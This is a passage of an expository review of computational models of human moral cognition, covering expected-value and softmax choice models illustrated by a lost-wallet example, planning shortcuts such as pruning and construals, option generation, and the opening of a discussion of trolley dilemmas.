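# Computational models of human moral cognition and value-guided action planning

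## What a model of moral choice has to compute

Computational models of moral cognition describe how people judge right and wrong and act on those judgments. Each model takes a description of a situation and produces a choice or a rating through steps explicit enough to run on a computer. The field draws on moral psychology, economics and reinforcement learning, which studies how a person, animal or machine can choose good sequences of actions by estimating their value. Many of the models assume that people assign something like a number to each action they might take and use those numbers to guide their choices.

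Researchers differ slightly on what formal models add. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), complain that many theories of moral decision-making predict only that people will make a choice more often in some circumstances than in others. They want an algorithm that turns an input into a precise output. Cushman (2022), in *Computational Social Psychology*, argues that mental operations are so variable that psychologists rarely take a model's exact quantities seriously. For him, the main benefit is clarity. "Cooperation", for example, means different things to different readers until someone defines it as a particular strategy in a particular game. Even on this view, writing down a model forces researchers to specify what a verbal theory leaves out.

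A model of moral choice has to compute a lot even in a small case. For example, a person finds a wallet in the street with cash and the owner's address inside. The finder can keep it, leave it there, or return it, which would mean a detour and no gain.

### Deciding, judging and inferring

The finder has to make a moral decision about what to do with the cash. A passer-by who thinks it wrong to pocket the cash makes a moral judgment, and one who concludes that the finder is dishonest makes a moral inference. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) draw these distinctions in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* and point out that psychologists have mostly studied the three separately. Studies of decisions use real choices with consequences for other people, studies of judgment use imaginary dilemmas, and studies of inference use short descriptions of good and bad deeds.

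This makes the results hard to combine. Suppose that people who condemn pushing a man off a bridge to save several others also refuse to give a stranger electric shocks for money. The same distaste for harm might drive both responses, but the correlation can't show that it does, because the bridge dilemma does not measure any computation. If there were no correlation, differences between the two tasks might explain why. People's judgments and decisions can also really differ. Yu and colleagues describe hypocrisy as such a difference, as when someone keeps the wallet and condemns the next person who does. We therefore need separate evidence before treating a model that fits people's judgments as a model of their decisions.

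How people reason is also a separate question from how they should reason. Awad and colleagues call the study of people's actual moral beliefs and behaviour "descriptive ethics", and the study of what is actually right and wrong "normative ethics". In one of their examples, a German commission on self-driving cars prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, although research on public opinion found that people were typically willing to spare the young over the old. A model that reproduces the public's answer is a good descriptive model, but its success is not evidence that the commission was wrong.

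The same formula can be used to prescribe how people should choose and to describe how they do choose, which often causes confusion. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts how decision theorists used axioms of rationality to derive the rule that an agent should maximise expected utility, and how the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky then showed that people systematically violate those axioms.

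### States, rewards and values

A state describes how things stand at one moment, such as the wallet lying on the pavement with the finder beside it and the owner elsewhere. An action is something the finder can do in that state, and an outcome is a state that the action leads to. A reward is a number attached to a state or to a feature of it. Cushman, for example, gives a salad a reward of 7, made up of 1 for the arugula, 3 for the vinaigrette and 3 for the candied pecans.

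A value measures how good or bad an action, outcome or state is on a stated dimension, such as moral value or hedonic value (how pleasant something is for the person it happens to). The value of an action is the reward a person can expect from it in the long run. An action is valuable only for the rewards it brings, which people want for their own sake. A value function assigns a value to every state or action. A plan is a sequence of actions that someone has chosen by working out where it would lead.

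Other people's welfare can be a reward like any other, so none of this makes people selfish. Cushman reviews decades of experiments in which people gave up money for fairness, generosity or revenge, anonymously and in one-time encounters, so they could not hope to get the money back.

For a single choice, the expected value of an action a is

Q(a) = Σ p(s | a) × R(s)

where the sum runs over every outcome s that might follow. In words: take each possible outcome, multiply its reward R(s) by its probability p(s | a) once the action has happened, and add up the results. Some invented numbers for the wallet make this concrete. Let the finder count 6 if the owner gets the wallet back and 0 if not, 4 for pocketing the cash, and −1 for the detour. If the finder leaves the wallet, there is a one-in-three chance that somebody else returns it. Then returning is worth 6 − 1 = 5, keeping is worth 4,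 and leaving is worth one third of 6, which is 2.

An agent who always took the best option would return the wallet every time. People are less regular than that, so modellers add a rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax rule:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options b, including a. An option's share of the total probability grows steeply with its value. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the resulting behaviour as choosing the most valuable option most often, with occasional mistakes or exploration. The parameter β, the "inverse temperature", controls how often those happen. At β = 0 the finder picks at random, choosing each option a third of the time. At β = 1 the wallet numbers give about 70.5 percent for returning, 26 percent for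 keeping and 3.5 percent for leaving. At β = 3 returning rises to about 95 percent.

With only two options, the rule reduces to an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−β × D)), where D is the difference between their values. *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* gives both forms and stresses that the choice depends only on this difference.

Multiplying every value by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine the unit in which a person values things. Anyone who takes values from a source that uses a different scale has to estimate β again. The rule also implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available, which may not be true of people. At β = 1, for example, the finder is 2.7 times as likely to return the wallet as to keep it, whether or not the finder could also leave it where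 it was.

### What the wallet requires

Most of the work in that calculation happened before the formulas came in. A model has to supply five things:

- A description of the situation. The model needs to represent that the object is a wallet, that it belongs to someone, and that the owner can be found.
- A set of options. Return, keep and leave make up the whole list only by stipulation. A real finder could ask in the nearest shop, or post the wallet back without the cash. Cushman notes that everyday decisions offer far too many options to go through, and that people deliberate over the few that come to mind.
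- Predicted consequences, with their probabilities. The one-in-three chance of an honest passer-by was a prediction of this kind.
- Values on more than one dimension. The cash and the detour matter to the finder, the loss matters to the owner, and taking what belongs to somebody else may be wrong whatever follows.
- A way to combine those values. The numbers above simply added the owner's interest to the finder's. Halve the weight on the owner, and returning falls to 2 while keeping stays at 4. The finder now pockets the cash, though no fact about the situation has changed.

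*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that bears on the need for several dimensions. Assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent card case holding a grocery list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held local currency worth US$13.45. Employees contacted the owner for about 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where some wallets held US$94.15, the rate was 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with US$13.45 and 72 percent with US$94.15.

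A model that includes only the finder's gain predicts the opposite, that people return wallets less often when they hold more money. Adding concern for the owner reverses this prediction only if the finder cares more about the owner's money than about their own, because extra cash also makes keeping the wallet more attractive. Cohn and colleagues therefore use four components: the payoff from keeping the wallet, the effort of contacting the owner, concern for the owner, and aversion to seeing oneself as a thief. They could partly separate the last two by adding a key, which is valuable only to the owner. Wallets with a key were returned 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets with the same money and no key, which suggests concern for the owner. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, but the key made no reliable difference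 to this feeling.

The evidence for the thief component is the weaker of the two because it comes from people imagining the situation. The experiment also recorded only whether anyone contacted the owner, so its data don't distinguish an employee who took the money from one who left the wallet in a drawer, as a model of the three-way choice would have to. Intuition is no better a guide, since a separate sample of 299 Americans wrongly predicted that returns would fall as the money rose, from 73 percent to 65 to 55.

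### Embeddings and language models

In a laboratory task, the experimenter usually writes the situation and its quantities into the model by hand. This information could also come from learned representations of language.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a sentence, learned so that similar meanings lie close together. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea to linguists of the 1950s who noticed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. A reader who has never seen the word "ongchoi", but finds it in sentences about garlic and rice much like those about spinach, will guess that it is a leafy green. A computer can use the same clue by counting how often words occur near each other. In Wikipedia, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" occurs near "cherry" 5 times and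 near "computer" 1,670 times. These counts already form a crude embedding. Newer methods train a program to predict which words occur near each other and use the numbers it learns as the embedding, typically 50 to 1,000 per word, none of which has a clear meaning on its own.

To compare two embeddings v and w, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, (v · w) / (|v| × |w|). The numerator multiplies the embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by their lengths stops common words, which have larger counts, from looking similar to everything. The result ranges from 1 for embeddings that point the same way to −1 for those that point in opposite directions. Using counts for just "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for "information" and "digital" and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry". Cosine measures overall similarity, so it can be high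 for phrases that differ morally, such as "returning a wallet" and "stealing a wallet", which appear in mostly the same contexts. A moral score needs a more specific measure, such as position along a line through the space from wrong to virtuous.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the words "So long and thanks for", an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the network assigns a probability to each possible next word, such as 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "wasn't". It generates whole passages by repeatedly picking a word, adding it to the text and predicting the next. The largest models have many trillions of adjustable numbers, and they learn a good deal about the world by learning to predict text. For example, a network that can complete a sentence about being surrounded by roses, dahlias and peonies has learned that these are flowers.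 It can also learn to associate professors with "he" if people write about them that way. Text is also full of praise, blame and regret, hence the proposal that a model of moral choice could take its values from what a language model has learned.

### Same choices, different models

Two models that both predict the finder will return the wallet 70 percent of the time may still be different theories of the finder. The standard way to describe such differences comes from the vision scientist David Marr. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) uses a supermarket cash register as an example. One can explain what the register computes and why. It adds, because only addition meets four conditions that shoppers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and a refund cancels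 a purchase.

How the cash register adds is a separate question from what it computes and why. It needs a way to write numbers and a procedure for combining them, and there are many of each. Adding is easy in Arabic numerals and awkward in Roman ones. A physical device then carries out the procedure. A child who adds from right to left and carries the one may follow the same procedure as the register, although the two are made of different material. Marr calls the account of what is computed and why the computational theory. Psychologists now call the three levels of explanation computational, algorithmic and implementation.

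Expected value defines what a person computes when making a choice, but not how they compute it. Someone who finds a lost wallet could estimate the value of returning it by working through the consequences of each action, or by relying on a value learned from returning lost things in the past. Both methods lead to the same action until the circumstances become unusual. If the owner has died and left no heirs, the calculated value of returning the wallet drops at once, while the learned value stays the same.

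Response times can also distinguish models. The softmax rule gives only the probabilities of choices. In a drift-diffusion model, a person keeps sampling evidence about which option is better and stops once the evidence favors one of them by a threshold amount. The two correspond closely on choices, as *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* observes, but a drift-diffusion model also predicts how long the choice takes. This has already changed the interpretation of one moral finding, the speed of generous decisions. Cushman describes later work in which a single drift-diffusion process produces a similar pattern with no separate automatic system, whereas some earlier researchers had taken the speed as a sign that generosity is automatic and selfishness deliberate.

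A finder might return the wallet without valuing anything. Cushman lists reflexes, copying other people and repeating past behaviour among the ways people select actions. Each could produce the same honest act, so choices alone cannot rule them out. The case that value plays a part in social decisions relies instead on brain imaging. Decisions about fairness, giving and punishment engage the same regions as choices that don't involve other people, including the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

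## How people plan and which options they consider

In the wallet example, the finder made a single choice among three actions, but most actions lead to further choices. A finder who decides to return the wallet can post it or walk to the owner's address. If nobody answers the door, the finder can wait, try a neighbour or push the wallet through the letterbox.

### Search through a decision tree

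Most theories of planning describe it as a search through a decision tree. The root of the tree is the present state. Each branch is an action that leads to a new state, from which further branches grow. The planner follows a path in imagination, adds up the rewards along it and compares the total with the totals of other paths. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use a standard formula for the value of a plan. With R(s) again standing for the reward in state s, it reads:

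V(s) = R(s) + Σ π(a | s) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the plan selects action a in state s. The first sum runs over the actions and the second over the states s′ that might follow. The value of a state is its own reward plus the average value of the next state under the plan. The next state's value depends on the state after that, so an exact answer requires following every path to its end.

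There are usually far too many paths to check them all. With b options at each of d steps, there are b^d possible sequences of actions. If the finder always has four options, looking one step ahead means considering 4 sequences, two steps 16, three steps 64 and ten steps 1,048,576. Checking the ten-step sequences nonstop at one per second would take twelve days. If each action could also turn out in two ways, there would be more than a billion ten-step paths, and checking them would take 34 years.

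In chess, each player has about thirty moves available on a typical turn. That makes about 900 continuations after one move each and roughly 729 million after three moves each. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* that planning a route or cooking a meal presents the same difficulty. Some algorithms skip only branches guaranteed to be worse than ones already examined, but even these require a lot of computation and rely on information that people rarely have. People must therefore use shortcuts that sometimes miss the best plan.

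### Pruning after a loss

One such shortcut is to stop examining a branch as soon as it turns bad. To test whether people do this, Huys and colleagues had participants move between six boxes by pressing one of two keys. A given key pressed in a given box always led to the same next box. Typical moves won or lost 20 points, a few won 140, and a few lost a larger amount, which was 140 points for one group of participants, 100 for a second and 70 for a third. On each trial, participants started from a random box and made between two and eight moves, trying to finish with the highest total. An eight-move trial has 256 possible sequences.

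Whether pruning lowered people's scores depended on the size of the large loss. Participants facing the 140-point loss could ignore everything beyond it without giving up points, because some equally good sequence always avoided it. In the other two groups, the best sequence often went through the large loss to reach the large gain behind it, but people still pruned, even though this lost them points. People were willing to take a loss to collect the 140 points when only three moves remained, but when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move tree, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

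Huys and colleagues then compared several models of these choices. In 77 percent of choices, a model that searched the whole tree gave the higher value to the key that people pressed. Adding a fixed chance of giving up the search at each step improved the fit. Adding a separate chance of stopping just after a large loss improved it again, which is the main evidence for pruning. For example, a path that loses 70 points and then wins 140 has a true value of 70. Someone who stops looking after a large loss 60 percent of the time (an invented figure) sees the 140 points only 40 percent of the time, so on average they value the path at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, which is less than a path worth 0.

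Pruning differs from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A loss-averse person considers the 140-point gain and still finds the 70-point loss too painful, whereas a person who prunes never considers the gain. Both can lead to the same choice in a single case, but Huys and colleagues found evidence of pruning even after accounting for loss aversion.

Pruning is called Pavlovian because it looks like a reflex that persists even when it does harm. Pigeons similarly keep pecking at a light that predicts food, even if every peck cancels the food. People who reported more symptoms of low mood, at levels below clinical depression, pruned more.

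One box usually led to the 140-point gain, but entering it lost 20 points. With two or more moves left, people sensibly entered it 90 percent of the time. With only one move left, they could not reach the gain and would have won 20 points by pressing the other key, yet they still entered the box on about 40 percent of trials. Its past rewards seem to have drawn them to it. The best model also had to include this attraction, and it predicted 91 percent of choices. So values from past experience affected people's plans even in a task built for planning, where a purely habitual model fitted far worse.

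*Models of morality* uses the same reflex to help explain judgments about trolley dilemmas, in which saving several people means harming one. The losses in the experiment were only points, so it can't show whether the thought of hurting someone stops a search in the same way.

### When further thought is worth its cost

Pruning determines where a planner stops searching one branch. A planner also has to decide which branch to examine next and when to stop thinking altogether. In principle, these decisions have a best answer too, because thinking takes time and effort and is useful only if it changes what the person does.

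Suppose the finder's best plan so far is worth 5 points, and another plan is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. Examining the second plan has a half chance of revealing a 3-point improvement, so it gains the finder 1.5 points on average. The finder should examine it if that gain outweighs the effort. If the best plan so far were worth 9, examining the second plan could not change the choice, so any effort spent on it would be wasted.

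Researchers have tested this idea with a task called Mouselab-MDP, which shows what information people look at as they plan. Participants see a network of circles and plan a three-move route through it. Each circle hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a circle reveals the amount but imposes a three-second wait. Researchers need to record the clicks because the final route reveals little about how someone planned. One version of the task has eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion orders in which someone might inspect the circles.

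People searched efficiently. They chose a path that was currently the most promising on 81.5 percent of clicks, compared with 51.7 percent for random clicking. On average, they earned within one point of the most they could have earned with the same number of clicks. An optimal model, which maximises points minus a penalty for looking, best fit 45 participants. Another 41 were closer to a simple rule of always following the most promising path, which does almost as well in this setting.

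A second experiment changed where the large gains and losses could be. When they came only at the first step of each path, the optimal strategy was to check every first step before going deeper, and when they came only at the last step, the optimal strategy was to follow one path to its end. Participants switched strategies accordingly. In a third experiment they could click on any circle in any order, and many started from the end when the largest amounts were there. They still preferred to search forwards. When all the circles had the same range of rewards, 92.4 percent of their clicks continued from a circle they had already uncovered, against 75.5 percent for the optimal model.

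Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this view. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* links the time players spend on a move to how much they stand to gain by thinking about it.

These results seem to conflict with those on pruning. If people adjust their search to what they gain and lose by it, the participants who lost points by pruning should have stopped. A difference between the tasks might explain this. Mouselab-MDP displays the rewards a person has uncovered and requires a deliberate action to uncover each one, whereas participants in the pruning experiment had to do the whole search in their heads. People may plan more sensibly when they have less to remember. If so, a reflex such as pruning would most influence decisions made without memory aids, which include most moral decisions.

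### Simplified pictures of the task

The shortcuts so far all search only part of a given tree. Ho and colleagues propose that people also simplify the task itself, planning with a reduced picture of it called a construal. In their example, someone wants to move a coffee table across a living room. A construal that leaves out the couch makes planning easy, but the person may then back into the couch while pulling the table. A construal that includes every object in the room would prevent this but require much needless thought.

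The value of a construal c is therefore

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where VOR stands for "value of representation". π_c is the plan that looks best within the construal, and U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real task, with everything the construal left out. C(c) is the mental cost, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of elements included.

The experiments used mazes in which people lose 1 point for every step until they reach the goal. The model also subtracts 1 point for each obstacle included in a construal. Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, only one of which blocks the direct route, and the shortest way round takes 14 steps. A construal containing only the blocking obstacle leads to the 14-step plan and scores −14 − 1 = −15. A construal containing all seven leads to the same plan but scores −14 − 7 = −21. An empty construal has no deduction for obstacles, but its plan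 runs into the blocking obstacle and gets stuck, which is far worse than either. The model therefore predicts that people will notice the one obstacle and largely ignore the other six.

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The ratings followed the model's predictions, including when participants had to plan the whole route before moving and when they gave the ratings before carrying out the plan.

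People might simply notice whatever lies near their route, so a later experiment included obstacles that were far from the best path but still mattered for finding it, as an obstacle can when it blocks a better route. Participants then saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

Two control groups did no planning. One looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along another person's route. What these groups remembered did not fully account for what the planners remembered. Ho and colleagues also hid the obstacles and let people reveal each one by moving the mouse over it. The model predicted which obstacles people looked at and for how long. Across nine measures, the model remained a significant predictor when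 the analysis included ten other predictors, among them measures of distance and models of ordinary tree search.

This is good evidence that people plan with a selective picture of a maze, but it is harder to extend to moral choice. In this model, a construal can leave out causes and effects, but the rewards stay complete. The model can therefore represent a finder who forgets that the owner will need the key tonight, but not one who never thinks of the owner as someone with interests, because that finder has left out a value.

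The distinction affects how we interpret selfish behaviour. Someone who never thinks of the owner will make the same choices as someone who considers the owner but doesn't care. A memory test like the one used with the mazes could distinguish them, since only the second person should remember details about the owner.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, extend the formula to attention shaped by past experience. A driver in southern California, for example, may learn to ignore ice that a driver in North Dakota has learned to look out for. The extended model adds a bias term to the value of each construal, so habit can add an irrelevant object to the construal or leave out a relevant one. Banerjee and colleagues partly succeeded in recovering these biases from behaviour alone, but biases about the most consequential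 objects were harder to recover because the need to avoid disaster outweighed the habit. People might learn to overlook certain people's interests in the same way, but the study used only simulated drivers, and the hazards were ice, cones and parked cars.

### How people build a construal

The formula defines the best construal but doesn't specify how people find it. To get predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer plan with every subset of the obstacles, which means 128 subsets for seven obstacles. They state that this procedure is not an account of how people think, and two papers from 2026 try to provide one.

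da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, looked at the part played by visual attention. Psychologists often compare attention to a spotlight, which lights up a limited area along with whatever happens to be there. If the spotlight helps to form construals, people should notice irrelevant obstacles that stand next to relevant ones. To find out, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues reanalysed two of the earlier maze datasets and ran a new laboratory experiment that tracked eye movements. They used people's awareness of the other obstacles in a maze to predict their awareness of a given one.

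In the first dataset, awareness of an obstacle rose with awareness of its two nearest neighbours (coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29) and fell with awareness of the two furthest away (−0.13 each). The original model predicts no such effect, and the effect remained when the analysis controlled for that model's predictions. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. The effect varied a good deal in strength from person to person, and people who showed it most also tended to be very aware of some obstacles and barely aware of others.

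The layout of the maze also affected which obstacles people noticed. People can direct attention to one side of their visual field fairly easily, so da Silva Castanheira and colleagues measured how far the relevant obstacles were concentrated on the left or the right. The more one-sided the obstacles were, the closer people's awareness came to the optimal construal. How people represent a task therefore depends partly on how the information is arranged, regardless of its value. The finding refines the earlier theory, but usefulness still predicts much of what people notice.

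Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. To know exactly how good a construal is, a planner has to test the plan it produces in the full task. But a planner who can do that has already represented the whole task, so choosing the best simplification takes more work than not simplifying.

Their alternative builds the picture during planning. The planner starts with only the goal, the object to be moved and any features common to every maze. It then repeats three steps:

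- Simulate the next move using only what is in the picture so far.
- Look at the real scene near the imagined position for anything about to get in the way.
- Add any such object to the picture. Objects that have gone unused for a while may drop out again.

The two theories make different predictions for a maze with two equally promising routes, one of which has an obstacle further along. Under the original theory, people should always represent that obstacle, because it affects which route is best. Under the just-in-time theory, only people who imagine the blocked route first will come across it.

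Chen and colleagues compared the models on the data from the earlier maze experiments. The models predicted people's memory of obstacles about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for the just-in-time model and 0.93 for the original model. The just-in-time model did much better in the two experiments where people uncovered obstacles with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 and 0.95 against 0.74. These two experiments are more informative because they record how people's representation of the maze develops, while memory reflects only the final representation. In computer-generated mazes, the just-in-time model also represented fewer objects on average. It gave the best balance of plan quality, computation and memory under most assumptions about how heavily to weight each. Chen and colleagues also found support for the model in a task where people predicted where a ball would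 land after falling through a set of obstacles.

Both tasks suit this method unusually well. Obstacles affect only what comes near them, and the whole scene stays in view, so a planner who looks along the imagined path will find whatever matters. But the consequences of a moral choice are often far away and out of sight. Someone who finds cash and imagines pocketing it pictures a street and some banknotes, and nothing in that simulation leads them to think of the owner discovering the loss at a shop till. If people build their mental pictures just in time, they may overlook a victim because their simulation never came near one. That would be a simple, testable explanation for some thoughtless behaviour, but nobody has yet applied the model to a moral problem.

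### Immoral acts that seem impossible

In all of these tasks, the experimenter fixed the list of actions. Outside the laboratory, people have to come up with the options themselves, and morality may affect which ones they think of.

Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) describes an experiment by psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman. Participants read about people trying to solve a problem and judged whether various solutions were possible. Some solutions were immoral, such as a mugging, and others broke the laws of physics, such as turning a hat into a candy bar. Half had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had to wait 1.5 seconds before answering. Participants who waited called a quarter of the immoral actions impossible, while those who answered quickly called as many as half impossible.

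TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* gives a lower figure for hurried participants, almost 40 percent, and describes "impossible" answers as rare after reflection. It also reports that time pressure made no real difference to answers about ordinary actions like taking a taxi, so hurried participants were not just saying "impossible" more often to everything. They did say it more often about irrational actions, though the effect was smaller than for immoral ones, which suggests that the tendency applies to bad ideas in general and not only to wrongdoing.

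Cushman's explanation is that people who want to act well have little use for a complete list of physically possible actions. Leaving out actions they shouldn't take anyway saves effort, and an action that never seems possible can't become tempting.

Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the methods before the results exist. The effect depended on how immoral the action was, and differed between killing a person and torturing a child. They also expected a wartime setting to change the answers, because soldiers may kill enemy combatants but not civilians, but the answers did not change as they expected. One possible reason is that people's quick sense of what can be done reflects how wrong an action usually is, and adjusts poorly when the usual rule doesn't apply.

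A less interesting explanation of these experiments is that people with about a second to answer may not distinguish "Is this possible?" from "Is this all right?" and may answer both from the same overall impression. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* reports relevant data. In one of its twelve stories, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class, then discovers that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. She could serve ice cream instead, lie about the nuts, postpone the party for a month, or zap the nuts out of the cake. Participants answered one of five moral questions about 240 such actions, such as whether an action was morally acceptable or whether someone should do it.

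After reflection, people gave quite different answers to the five questions when the action was immoral, with an average correlation between answers of only 0.23. When they had to answer within 1.55 seconds, the correlation rose to 0.83. Hurried participants were also more likely to say that improbable and impossible actions were not permissible, even ones that wrong nobody, such as zapping nuts out of a cake. The paper concludes that quick moral judgments draw on a default idea of what is possible. A simpler explanation, that hurried people base all their answers on a single impression of "no good", fits the data about as well because it would also make the answers converge.

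On either interpretation, people make a fast, rough evaluation before a careful one. It remains uncertain whether the fast evaluation keeps immoral actions from coming to mind. These experiments showed participants an action and asked them only to say yes or no to it. To learn what comes to mind unprompted, researchers have to let people produce their own options.

### What comes to mind

*Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* argues that options already have some value to people when they come to mind. For example, people deciding what to do this evening don't consider standing on their heads or buying seven cans of tomatoes. The paper distinguishes an option's intrinsic value, which is how pleasant it feels to pursue, from its extrinsic value, which is how well it serves a particular goal. Yoga can have both, since it is relaxing and makes people more flexible.

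In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues built a model on a similar distinction. In the model, each action has a stored value, which is how good it has been on average in the past, and a contextual value, which depends on the present situation. A few actions come to mind, with probabilities proportional to their stored values. The person then works out the contextual value of each and chooses among them.

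A simulation shows why this would be a sensible arrangement. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up stored values takes no time, working out one action's value in the current situation takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action finds the best one but has time to perform it only once, while an agent that relies only on stored values can act 41 times but often chooses poor actions. Evaluating every action was never the most successful strategy, and unless stored values matched the current situation perfectly, the most successful agents considered between 2 and 12 actions before each choice.

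Nine experiments with 3,972 participants tested whether people work this way. In the first, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each dish in general and how suitable it was for that night.

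Of the dishes that came to mind, 66 percent scored above the midpoint for general liking but only 49 percent for suitability. Of the dishes people chose, 85 percent scored above the midpoint for suitability. General liking strongly predicted which dishes came to mind, and suitability predicted this more weakly. Once a dish had come to mind, suitability strongly predicted whether people chose it, and general liking no longer helped predict the choice. In a follow-up, general liking also predicted which dishes came to mind better than how often people ate them did, so familiarity does not fully explain the result.

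People can misremember which options they considered, and people probably also searched for "soft food" directly. Morris and colleagues therefore created new values in the laboratory. Participants made 132 choices between months of the year, with each month earning them between 1 and 12 points. For an unrelated task, they then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Participants knew the points no longer counted, but months that had earned more points still came to mind more often. The effect was small but appeared again in a preregistered replication. Among the months that came to mind, the old points had no detectable influence on which one people chose.

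Morris and colleagues asked some participants to name the dinner they would most want someone to cook for them, and others to name the one they would least want. People looking for a bad dinner were over six times more likely to report thinking of dishes they liked than people looking for a good dinner were to report thinking of dishes they disliked. If value were just another property people used to search memory, they should be able to search for low values as easily as high ones. A version with months of the year gave a weaker result in the same direction, which Morris and colleagues call preliminary.

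In *How we know what not to think* (2019), Phillips, Morris and Cushman draw on research from across the cognitive sciences to propose that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. On this view, wrong actions don't come to mind for the same reason that bad options for dinner don't, which is that their stored values are low.

Two findings from the month experiments complicate that account. The very worst months came to mind somewhat more often than the poor ones, perhaps because extreme values are memorable. And when every month lost points, a month's value had no detectable effect on whether people thought of it. Morris and colleagues suggest perhaps only values learned from gains help bring options to mind. In that case, a history of punishment for stealing would do little to keep theft out of someone's thoughts, and a terrible act might come to mind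 because it is terrible. Someone who judges a suggested theft impossible could still have thought of it first.

### Two uses of value in a moral choice

A moral model that follows this evidence needs to use value twice, first to propose options and then to compare them. The values used at each step can differ, which changes the result in the wallet example. In the earlier calculation, returning the wallet was worth 5, keeping it 4 and leaving it 2, and at β = 1 the finder returned it about 70 percent of the time. If only two options come to mind, and the finder's stored values favour keeping and leaving, then with the same numbers and β the finder keeps the wallet 88 percent of the time and never returns it.

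A researcher who assumed that the finder had considered all three options would wrongly conclude that the finder cares little about the owner, even though the finder's values haven't changed. Most laboratory studies of moral decisions prevent this error by presenting every option on the screen. As a result, researchers can learn little from them about how people behave when they have to think of the honest option themselves.

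The value that determines which options come to mind may not be a moral one. In the second food experiment, participants chose a dinner to cook for a friend on crutches, which they would not eat themselves. How much they generally liked a dish still predicted whether it came to mind, far better than its suitability for the friend did. Someone trying to help another person may start from a list shaped by their own tastes and choose considerately from it. A model can't represent this with a single score for each action, moral or hedonic, because generating the options requires a score that doesn't depend on the situation, and choosing among them requires one that does.

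None of the planning and option-generation experiments came closer to a moral problem than that dinner. Huys and colleagues and Mouselab-MDP used points, the construal studies used mazes, and Chen and colleagues used falling balls. The experiments on possibility included lying and violence, but their participants judged other people's actions and didn't plan any themselves. There is fairly strong evidence that people prune, simplify and draw on stored values when they plan in general, but that they do so in moral planning is so far an inference.

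An experiment could test that inference with existing methods. Participants would read open-ended problems like the lost wallet, choose what to do, and list every option that came to mind. They would then rate each option for how wrong it usually is, how wrong it would be in this case, and how much they would gain from it. If usual wrongness predicts which options people list and wrongness in this case predicts which one they choose, moral decisions work like choosing what to have for dinner. If most people list tempting but wrong options, then people reject those options by evaluating them, and the sense that they are impossible arises only after they have come to mind.

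## Values stored on actions and values computed from outcomes

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett proposed that moral judgment draws on two values. A person stores one value on the action itself, based on how it has turned out before, and computes the other from what the action would lead to now. On this theory, a moral dilemma is hard when the two values conflict. People choosing dinner use a similar pair of values when they think of dishes they have generally liked and then pick one that suits the evening.

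### The trolley cases

The theory's main examples are two imaginary dilemmas from philosophy. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can flip a switch that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, someone can push a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet most people accept flipping the switch and reject pushing the man. Ayars (2016) says in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* that about 90 percent of people reject the push, though at least one study found a lower figure.

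Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after philosophical theories that judge actions by their outcomes, and the refusal "deontological", after theories that judge actions by rules. The labels describe people's answers, which they may reach without holding either theory.

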